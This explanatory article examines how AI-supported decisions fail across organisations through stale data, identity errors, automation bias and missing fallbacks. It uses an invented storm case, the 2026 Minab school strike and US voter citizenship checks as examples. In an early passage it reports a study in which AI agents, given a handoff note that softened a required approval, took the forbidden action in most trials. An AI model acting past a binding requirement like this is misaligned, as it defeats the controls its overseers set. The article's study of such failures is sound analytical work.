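# How AI-supported decisions fail across organisations: stale data, identity errors, automation bias and missing fallbacks

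## What is a sociotechnical failure path?

Many operational decisions now pass through several organisations. One keeps the data, another runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model on it, a third approves the output and a fourth acts on it. They form a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations, rules and machines produce an outcome together. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery coined the term around the time of the Second World War, from their work with English coal miners. Such a system can harm somebody even when each organisation in it follows its own rules. Official inquiries into cases involving AI are still few, so much of the evidence on how this happens comes from older automation, which used rules that engineers wrote by hand rather than models that learned from data.

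Suppose a storm has cut the power across a district. The power company cannot reconnect every address at once, so it uses a model to rank them. The health authority supplies a list of homes where someone depends on a breathing machine. An outside firm runs the model in a cloud service, on computers it reaches over the internet, and returns the ranking. Dispatchers at the power company approve the ranking and send out the crews. If the usual way of deciding fails, the fallback is a telephone line that households can ring to report that someone needs power to breathe.

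The end-to-end decision in this invented case takes much longer than the approval. It begins when someone at a clinic first records that a patient at a certain address has a breathing machine, and it ends when a crew restores the power or drives past. No single party probably sees the whole process.

A failure path includes handoffs, the points where data, a recommendation, authority or a task passes from one party or system to another. *Tool: Handoff*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines a medical handoff as a transfer of information along with authority and responsibility. It lists confusion over who is responsible, or over when authority passes, among the major contributors to medical error. In the storm case, the health authority sends a file, possibly without anyone having decided whether the recipient becomes responsible for noticing out-of-date entries.

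A handoff can also pass on the facts without making clear that a requirement is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in steps. A reviewing agent correctly found that an action lacked a required approval. A second step wrote a handoff note, and an executing agent used the note to decide what to do, without seeing the full policy. When the note kept the requirement unchanged, the executing agent never took the forbidden action. When the note deferred the matter to another owner, the requirement stopped working as a barrier in 76.7% of cases and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Often the note still mentioned the missing approval, but only as a remark. In a separate test on a fixed set of damaged notes, restoring the full requirement cut forbidden actions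 from 85.2% to zero. The tasks were synthetic, and the executing agent's baseline policy did not treat caveats alone as a reason to stop, so the percentages show how much the wording of a handoff can matter but are weak evidence of how often real workflows fail this way.

A component failure occurs when one part, such as a sensor, program or person, does not do what its specification or procedure requires. A hazard is a state of the whole system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) as a state in which a loss can occur under certain conditions. A home that has a breathing machine but no power, and is near the bottom of the ranking, is in a hazardous state even if nobody has been harmed yet and a neighbour's generator could still prevent harm.

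A failure path is the sequence of conditions and handoffs through which an end-to-end decision causes harm. It may include component failures, but harm can also occur without any component failing. Whether a failure path without a component failure makes sense depends on what one thinks an accident is, and safety researchers have given three rather different accounts.

### A chain of events

Heinrich's domino model, from the 1930s, represents an accident as five falling dominoes: social environment and ancestry, a fault of the person, an unsafe act or condition, the accident and the injury. In the model, removing one domino prevents the injury. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that all but the first domino focus mainly on the person as the cause.

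Chains of events are easy to draw after the fact, which is part of the problem with them. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) uses the example of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to take the approach by a radio beacon called Rozo, and later typed R into the flight management system, an automated navigation aid with no learned model. R meant Rozo on the approach chart but Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, in the flight management system, so the aircraft turned toward mountains.

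Neither event is disputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them. For example, the captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot. The software did not show that the first beacon it listed was not the nearest one. The company that supplied both the charts and the database had not told airlines how they differed, and no worldwide standard covered such databases. Each explanation fully accounts for the sequence and suggests a different party to correct, so an investigator who picks only one is making a choice that the facts do not require.

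The analyst chooses where a failure path starts. An account of the 1984 Bhopal chemical plant disaster can start with a maintenance worker leaving out a disk during a pipe-washing operation. Leveson starts years earlier, with cost cuts that led the plant to turn off refrigeration, postpone maintenance and reduce its workforce, until almost any slip could have set off the disaster. A similar leak the year before did not have the same catastrophic consequences.

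The same objection applies to a failure path, since it is also a sequence. Including conditions as well as events helps somewhat, because the path can then include a contract signed two years before the storm as well as the dispatcher's click. But there is still no natural first step, so anyone who draws the path has to explain why it starts where it does.

### Layers of defence

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) asked how and why defences fail when accidents happen. He pictured a system's alarms, procedures and trained staff as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice seldom matters, but when holes in many slices briefly line up, a hazard can pass through them all and cause harm. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the work. Others come from latent conditions,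 such as an alarm no one trusts or a shift with too few people. Designers, procedure writers and managers create these conditions, which may lie dormant for years.

According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew the first version of the Swiss cheese diagram on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and Rob Lee later suggested the cheese image. AI developers now use the same idea and call it defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes a cheese diagram with slices for training, filters at deployment, monitoring after release and societal resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management.

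How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in a hundred times, both fail together once in ten thousand. If the second fails whenever the first does, the pair is no better than one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises this question about AI safety techniques, which may share weaknesses. In the storm case, a dispatcher's check of the ranking against the health authority's list adds no protection when the list is wrong.

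Critics say that the cheese picture hides this. Leveson has written that it assumes the barriers are independent and the holes line up partly by chance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) groups it with older models that assume failure is random. This criticism seems only partly fair to Reason, who wrote in the article that presents the picture that mishaps are "far from being random" and that organisations can find latent conditions before they do damage. Larouzee and Le Coze add that the critics have focused on the simplified drawing of 2000 and overlooked Reason's other versions, and that the model covers senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff.

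Larouzee and Le Coze report a 2005 survey by Perneger of health professionals who felt at ease with the model. Only about half of them correctly interpreted the arrow through the holes in the drawing, and few thought of adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer. The objection about randomness therefore applies more to the drawing, and to anyone who uses it to justify multiplying failure rates, than to what Reason wrote.

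A safeguard can work exactly as its designers intended and still help to cause an accident. This case is harder to explain with a model of layered defences, because the slice that represents the safeguard has no obvious hole.

### Safety as a property of the whole

Leveson's 2004 paper describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer running ordinary software, with no learned model, controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did both. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went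 into the atmosphere.

Every part had met its specification. A more reliable computer would have held the water at the wrong rate just as faithfully.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands was a larger and more complicated failure, also without a learned model. During a restart, operators warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Early tests had supported that belief, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. Gas formed and the pressure rose. A protection system closed the outlet to the flare, the plant's exhaust system for gas, to keep liquid out of it, but this also trapped the gas. The relief devices could not cope with the pressure, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the protective equipment worked as its designers intended.

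From such cases Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts interact and that nobody can find by inspecting them singly. A valve can be reliable, in that it probably does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. To call the valve safe means nothing until one knows the plant around it. (Why parts that each keep their promises can combine badly also has a more formal explanation.)

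Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A controller, human or automatic, acts on an internal picture of the process and uses feedback to keep that picture current. When the feedback is wrong, missing or late, the controller can act sensibly on a picture that no longer matches the world. The dispatchers after the storm are controllers, and most of their picture of who needs power comes from a list that another organisation wrote. In Leveson's approach, hazard analysis searches for such dangerous combinations before they occur.

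Whether "no part failed" arguably depends on what counts as a failure. Somebody wrote a bad instruction for the English reactor. At Moerdijk the operators lacked training for the startup and raised the heat when it was already too high, and the company did not follow its own procedures for managing change. Most people would call those failures, and Leveson does not deny that people made bad decisions. On this account, component failures still cause accidents. The disagreement is over the remedy. If an instruction is wrong for the situation, making each part follow its instructions more reliably does not reduce the hazard.

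### What a model's score can establish

Kroll and colleagues apply this argument to AI. The "AUC" in their title stands for "area under the curve", a common score for a model that sorts cases into two groups. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case from the group it is looking for higher than a randomly chosen case from the other group, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Kroll and colleagues class such scores, along with benchmark results for fairness, robustness or alignment, as properties of a component. They consider good scores necessary but not enough to establish safety. They reserve the term "AI system" for the whole deployed arrangement, including procurement, review and approval.

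In the storm case, a perfect score could be misleading. Suppose the firm tests its model on past records and uses the health authority's list to define who was urgent. A patient missing from the list then counts as not urgent, so ranking that patient's home low improves the model's score. The AUC can reach 1.0 even if the model gives low priority to a patient whose battery is running down.

Kroll and colleagues cite a real case that comes close to this, in which a learned model allocated healthcare to high-risk patients. The model used the cost of each patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this.

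The other evidence from Kroll and colleagues is more mixed. They describe Chernobyl as a disaster in which investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure by the operators. In 2000, Reason cited it as a case of operators violating plant procedures and switching off safety systems one after another. These accounts contradict each other, so Chernobyl is poor evidence for either theory. Most of the accidents that Kroll and colleagues discuss also involved no learned model, and they chose the accidents for their bad outcomes, so the collection cannot show how often high-scoring models end up in unsafe systems. They leave open whether Leveson's methods will carry over to AI systems, whose behaviour often comes from examples instead of written procedures. But the English reactor still supports their central claim that good components do not guarantee a safe system,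 since one sound example is enough to establish it.

### Six ways into the storm decision

Trouble could enter the reconnection decision from at least six sources:

- Data: a patient moved in the spring, and the health authority's list still has the old address when the storm comes in the autumn.
- Identity: two streets in the district share a name, and the matching program attaches the breathing machine to the wrong one.
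- Contracts: the health authority has agreed to send a list each month and the firm has agreed to rank whatever list it receives, but no contract requires anyone to check the list on the day of a storm.
- Infrastructure: the storm that cuts the power also knocks out the telephone line.
- Models: the firm installs a new version that gives less weight to medical need, and the dispatchers do not hear of it.
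- Human workflow: a dispatcher with hundreds of addresses to approve before dark accepts the ranking without opening a single record.

Several of these can occur on one path. The health authority's list was correct when it was made and arrived on the agreed date, but the patient has since moved. The model ranks the old address first, as it should given its data, and the dispatcher sees nothing odd and approves. A crew restores power to an empty house, and when the patient tries to ring the telephone line from the new address, it is dead.

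## What went wrong before the strike on the school in Minab?

The storm case is invented, but an outdated record also contributed to a real and much larger disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war of the United States and Israel against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school building had once been part of that base.

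Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm in war, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least two missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, the text of a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and two Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iranian officials put the number of dead at 175 or more.

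The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at, so the mistake lies in how the school became a target. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Much of the legal question is whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target, a duty that Human Rights Watch (2026) set out soon after the strike.

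### How good the evidence is

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. A general from outside US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, led the inquiry and sent findings to Central Command in April, according to Zachary Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In mid-October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report seems to have remained unpublished as of early December.

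Most of what is public about the decision comes from officials who would not give their names. Those who spoke to Bloomberg had taken part in the inquiry and said they could share only some of what they knew. CNN's account of ignored warnings relies on three people. Dozens of other articles retell one of these two investigations, so they add little confirmation. Satellite images of the site and the public statement by Palantir Technologies, which makes the military's targeting software, are firmer evidence because other people can check them.

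After a noteworthy strike, analysts almost always carry out a third, deeper stage of damage assessment, reviewing all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, so the assessment may not exist. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace it.

### A base that became a school

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialised analysts designate a building years in advance, under several layers of oversight, but that the entry might not be reviewed again until someone considers a strike. Much then depends on a check just before the attack, when there may be the least time for it.

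The database listed the Minab compound as an IRGC facility, which was presumably correct when an analyst entered it, but the site later changed. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school also had its own website and was active on social media. An ordinary web search might have raised doubts about the database entry.

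The IRGC still used the base next to the school, which probably made the error harder to see. An analyst checking whether the IRGC still used the compound could truthfully have said yes. To correct the entry, someone had to notice that the compound was now two separate sites. As late as May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base.

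The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, more than on Iran's navy. Analysts did not manage to update every record before the war, and they refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first, according to CNN reporting relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Checking missile launchers before buildings makes sense because launchers move, but analysts who prioritise sites only by movement will leave until last the buildings whose use has changed.

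At least one analyst noticed the changes at Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that this person recorded them in 2019 in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database. The database kept the old classification. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the Pentagon had ignored the analyst's concerns and why officials had gone on revalidating the school as a target. "Ignored" may be the wrong word, because one of CNN's sources said the finding never reached the main database or the people making decisions. If so, the warning failed because nobody was responsible for transferring it to the record that others would use.

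The reports are harder to reconcile on the images the targeting staff used. The New York Times reported in June that the staff had relied on satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. That would date the imagery to early 2019, but the Los Angeles Times describes a commercial image from 2018 that already showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Either the staff's image was older than the report suggests, or it showed the changed site and nobody recognised a school. A newer image would have fixed only the first problem.

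### The handoff to Central Command

The DIA passed Central Command what officials call "target coding", which labelled the school building as a military target. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. In March, investigators did not yet know how the DIA had come to send outdated data, or whether it had anything newer.

The New York Times reports that Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what they receive from an intelligence agency, so they should have checked the label. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers should use imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite pictures, to update and verify the target. But many officers shared this duty, and people briefed on the inquiry could not yet say which of them had failed to carry it out. The newspaper adds that information sometimes goes unverified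 in the opening days of a war.

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform also gave the officers alerts that marked records as out of date and in need of fresh verification. A Bulgarian retelling of the CNN story, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve putting a site with such a record on the strike list. Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account, according to Straight Arrow News.

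If the account is right, the software detected that records were old, and people with the authority to override it did so. It is still unclear how much they could learn from an alert. An alert about a record's age would mean that nobody had checked the entry lately, without indicating that the building was now a school. If much of the target intelligence for Iran was a decade old, a large share of the list may have had the same mark, so commanders could have known they had a general problem without knowing which entries to check first. That would help explain why they went ahead, but it would hardly make the decision easier to defend, since they could have struck fewer targets on the first day.

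### Hours of work in minutes

The next stage was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and running military operations. It combines more than 150 kinds of data input and uses AI to help turn them into information commanders can act on. Senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

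Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, still under its old classification. It came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. IRGC naval facilities were high on Central Command's list, so a site with that label had a good chance of selection. On this account, Maven may have judged the importance of an IRGC naval facility correctly, and the error was in the outdated classification it was given.

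In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, much of this work took several minutes in Maven, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or over 40 an hour. That figure measures only the pace of the strikes, and nobody has published how long anyone spent on the Minab entry.

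The target then went through the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part. Maven now comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. This matters because a lawyer or commander who relies on the classification they receive is not independently checking it, so several people can approve a target based on a single old record.

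### Who was supposed to notice old data

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. The Los Angeles Times reports that a Palantir spokesperson denied the company was "responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

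Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts largely supported the company: the government has primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. (Who bears the legal responsibility in such a case is a separate question.)

Palantir's position amounts to promising useful output from Maven only if the data is sound. Some users thought the promise also covered checking the data. Palantir and these users could therefore each do their jobs as they understood them without either looking for an outdated classification.

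The users' belief was wrong but may have been understandable. If CNN's sources are right, another part of the Pentagon's software marked old records. None of the reports makes clear whether those alerts also appeared in Maven. Someone who knew that such alerts existed and saw none in Maven might have concluded that the entry was current. This would reconcile CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings with Bloomberg's report that staff waited for a warning, but no source has confirmed it.

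After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for anything that would rule out a target and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently possible to build, though its addition does not show that Palantir had earlier promised it. The number of errors the new functions miss is not public.

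### The team that did not review the site

Central Command once had a group whose work might have provided fresh information. The Pentagon built up its civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Their strategy, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to Allam (2026), *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

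Hegseth cut the staff of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of the posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry attributed this to a lack of staff and a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. Given that decision, even a full team might not have seen the target.

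The review was routine by then but not mandatory, so a planner could skip it without breaking a rule. It is uncertain whether the review would have saved the school. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year, but they were judging many operations together. The officials Bloomberg interviewed were less sure about Minab. Mapping civilians means looking at the place as it is now, so a reviewer would have had a source other than the DIA's label. The fence, entrances and playground had been visible for years.

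### Was AI to blame?

In March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. At the time, officials were telling reporters that AI was probably not the cause. The New York Times reported that investigators had considered AI models and other data programs as possible causes, but that the error was more likely a common human one. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error.

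Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that the mistake could have happened without the software. A human reviewer who had the same outdated information and did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target.

An earlier disaster shows that an old record and a recipient who trusts it are enough to cause such a strike. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the Central Intelligence Agency used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. No learned model was involved. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. This precedent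 doesn't rule out a role for AI at Minab, where the military prepared its targets differently.

The evidence that automation bias, in which people give an automated output more weight than it warrants, played a role comes mainly from officials who later described the inquiry to Bloomberg. They said some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, and named this as a contributing cause along with haste, gaps in the information and staff cuts. Their account deserves more weight than the early statements because it came after months of investigation and from people who took part in it. But they gave no figures for how often staff questioned Maven's recommendations, and no example of a reviewer who dropped doubts about Minab because of the software. Without these, it is hard to tell automation bias from a lack of time.

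No one has shown that an AI model picked out the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Cooper, who said that humans made the final decision on what to attack. Cooper's statement establishes who had the authority to decide, but not how closely anyone checked the targets first. Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military used with Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither statement is about the school in particular.

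Semafor's argument is sound but narrower than its headline. A person who relies only on the database will repeat its error, with or without AI. But Central Command's officers were supposed to get newer imagery when the data was old. Whether they did probably depended on how much time they had and whether they believed the software had already checked, and Maven could have affected both.

Speed does not explain everything either. The analyst's note had been in the wrong system for more than six years before the rush began, and if Kaine's letter is right, officials revalidated the target in that time without correcting the error. Much of the haste also came from the order to strike so many targets at once, which Maven only made easier to carry out. On the present evidence, the old record was the main source of the error. The rush and the reliance on Maven plausibly removed some of the last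 chances to catch it, but how much difference they made is unknown. The unpublished report may show whether the Minab entry had its own warning, which image the reviewers had open, and how long they looked at it.

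## How does out-of-date data get past every check?

The target record for the Minab compound was probably accurate when an analyst entered it, but it became wrong once part of the base became a school. Stale data is data that was correct when recorded but is wrong by the time somebody uses it. Ordinary validation rules rarely catch it, because they mostly test whether an entry is complete, well formed and consistent with other entries. A patient's old address, for example, can pass these tests because it has a real street and a valid postcode.

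Stale data is easy to confuse with data that was entered wrongly. If a clerk at the clinic types house number 14 instead of 41, the address was never right, and a newer copy of the list will repeat the mistake. A learned model can also be out of date when every record is current. Suppose the firm in the storm example trained its ranking model on years when nearly everyone with a breathing machine at home was elderly, and hospitals have since begun sending younger patients home with these machines. The model may rank the younger patients too low even with a perfect list, so the firm has to test it on current patients and probably retrain it.

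### When a fact was true and when someone recorded it

A record needs two times to show its age. Database designers call them valid time, the period when the fact was true, and transaction time, when the database stored it. If a patient moves on 3 April and tells the clinic on 20 May, the new address has a valid time starting on 3 April and a transaction time of 20 May. An investigator who wants to know what the clinic could have known on 1 May needs both.

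Usually nobody records when a fact stops being true, so the most useful date for a fact that can change unnoticed is the last day anyone confirmed it. This date is often lost when data is copied. The clinic confirms an address one October, the health authority exports it the next October, and the power company copies the export overnight. Each system stamps the row with the time it stored it. The dispatcher therefore sees a recent update time, which is correct for the copy but doesn't show when anyone last asked the patient. A rule that rejects any row more than a day old will accept this one.

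### How delays add up

If facts of some kind change at a constant rate r per year, regardless of their history, the chance that a record a years old is outdated is 1 − e^(−ra). A new copy is already as old as its source, so the delays along a chain of copies add up.

In the storm case, suppose the list has 2,000 homes and each entry goes out of date about once in five years, because the patient moves, dies or stops using the machine, so r is 0.2. The health authority sends its list every 30 days, the firm copies it every night, and the dispatchers' screens read from a cache, a temporary store that refreshes every six hours. Suppose the clinics last confirmed the entries a year before the export. The table gives the longest delays.

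| Age counted from | Greatest age | Chance an entry is outdated | Homes out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last cache refresh | 6 hours | 0.01% | fewer than 1 |
| Last nightly copy | 1.25 days | 0.07% | about 1 |
| Last monthly list | 31.25 days | 1.7% | 34 |
| Last confirmation with the patient | 396.25 days | 19.5% | 390 |

A dispatcher who trusts the time on the screen would expect almost no outdated entries, but there could be 390. Sending the list weekly instead of monthly would cut that only to about 370. Keeping the monthly list but asking patients every three months would cut it to about 130, so money is probably better spent on asking patients more often.

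The constant rate is a simplification, because patients who have just come home with a machine may change address or treatment much more often than those who have had one for years.

Sending copies more often seems an obvious improvement, but it can make data older. Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser showed this in *Real-time status* (2012), which analyses the age of information, the time since the source generated the newest update that has arrived. In their simplest model, updates leave the source at random moments and wait in line for a single server, which handles them in order and takes a random time over each. If μ is the number of updates the server can handle per minute and ρ is the share of its time that it is busy, the average age is

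(1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

The term 1/ρ shrinks as updates become more frequent, while ρ²/(1 − ρ) grows because the queue gets longer. The average age is lowest when ρ is about 0.53, which leaves the server idle almost half the time. Suppose the power company's computer needs ten minutes on average to load a list. The average age is about 35 minutes if a list arrives about every 19 minutes, and about 112 minutes if one arrives every 11 minutes.

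A computer that discards a waiting list whenever a newer one arrives would avoid most of this. But age of information is measured from when the source generates the list, so changing when lists are sent cannot make up for the year since the clinic last spoke to the patient.

### From a Social Security form to a voter roll

American states have recently checked tens of millions of voters against federal records in which citizenship can be years out of date. They use Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a service of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). SAVE automatically looks people up by name, birth date and identifying number. It uses fixed rules, not a learned model, to decide where to search next.

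SAVE began in 1987 to check whether immigrants were eligible for public benefits. Users searched for one person at a time and needed an immigration number issued by DHS, which election offices seldom have. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. By late May SAVE could search Social Security records and accept whole lists of voters. A USCIS official, David Jennings, later said on a video call that the team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica.

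The Social Security Administration (SSA) records an immigrant's citizenship status when the person applies for a Social Security number, often years before becoming a citizen. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that people have no duty to report a change of citizenship to the SSA until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. The SSA has also recorded citizenship for only about 40 years, as Putterman (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so its records are incomplete as well as out of date.

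A state then uploads a spreadsheet of voters, and SAVE sends the details to the SSA. The reply shows whether the name, birth date and number match, and gives a one-letter citizenship code. For a naturalised citizen with an old file, the identity checks can all succeed because the record belongs to the right person, even though the citizenship code is out of date. The fields the court lists do not include the date anyone last confirmed the code.

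More checks follow, but not for everyone. John Sauer, the US Solicitor General, described them to the Supreme Court in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026). If the SSA record does not confirm citizenship and a DHS number is available, SAVE searches 16 other federal systems, and an analyst reviews any case that remains unresolved. Without a DHS number, the automated search stops. SAVE then prompts the state for the number, which the state probably lacks, and the standard agreement tells the state to ask the voter for proof.

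A USCIS employee told Missouri that some of the most accurate citizenship data was in DHS's own records, but SAVE could not search it without that number. DHS could therefore hold the newer information and still return an answer based on the older. The court found that DHS had acknowledged in internal papers from July and September 2025 that gaps in the SSA data could produce false results, yet "assumes the accuracy" of that data when it runs SAVE.

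### The lists and their corrections

Missouri at first searched for only part of its roll, about 6,000 voters whom officials had some reason to think might not be citizens, and had results by October 2025. In early November USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, and sent amended results. Missouri used the amended results to make lists for its counties, and told county clerks to change the status of the listed voters so that those voters could not vote while the state checked.

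The list for Boone County had 74 names. The county clerk, Brianna Lennon, found that the second person on it had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from one of her staff. Her office's paperwork was newer than the federal record. In January 2026 the state sent revised lists, and Boone County's fell to 33 names and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133.

Missouri did not explain the revision in detail. USCIS had told the state that SAVE gained access to passport data between two of its searches. This probably accounts for much of the drop, because passport records are often more recent than SSA records for people born abroad. Zuzana Kocsisova of St. Louis, who became a citizen in 2019, was on the earlier list but not the revised one. The remaining names were still unverified.

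Texas checked its whole roll of more than 18 million voters against SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential non-citizens, whose names it sent to counties to investigate. In Denton County, 12 of 84 flagged voters proved they were citizens, an error rate of at least 14%. SAVE correctly flagged another 14, whom election workers had registered even though they had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens. The citizenship of the other 58 was unclear. Frank Phillips, who runs the county's elections, removed people who missed the deadline but suspected that most of them were citizens.

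These rates are not directly comparable. Missouri chose voters whose citizenship was already in doubt, a group likely to include many naturalised citizens with old SSA files, and then searched again with better data. Texas counties mostly counted people who came forward or whose papers another agency had. In the 97 Texas counties that gave usable answers to the newsrooms' survey, a little over 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens, which is a minimum. Published figures for Travis County also conflict. The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of the county's 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety, while The Washington Times (2026) gave the figure as 65.

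A low error rate across all voters can hide a high error rate among the voters flagged by SAVE. Seven states with about 35 million registered voters reported roughly 4,200 apparent non-citizens. If half of these people were citizens, the mistakes would affect only 0.006% of voters but 50% of those flagged. The ageing formula helps explain the difference, because people born in the United States seldom change citizenship and their records rarely go out of date. The errors are concentrated among immigrants who naturalise, and a search for records marked "non-citizen" selects the entries most likely to be out of date.

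USCIS told Congress that its accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and it lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The Washington Times reported that the figure covers manual checks by USCIS staff, so it does not measure how many people on a county's list are citizens. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the programme, called 98% good for a government system.

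### What the officials said

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, acknowledged that the system cannot always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He denied that the launch was reckless or untested, and said that when SAVE cannot verify someone, the state has to decide what to do. Sauer made the same point to the Supreme Court, arguing that SAVE never gives a definitive finding that someone is not a citizen, that it reports status at a "point in time", and that any harm to voters comes from what states do.

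State officials left it to others to check the results. The Texas secretary of state's office said it had not reviewed them before sending them to counties because it is not an investigative agency. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said no system was completely accurate. When asked whether his office should have restricted voters before verifying the results, he said that was a "good point".

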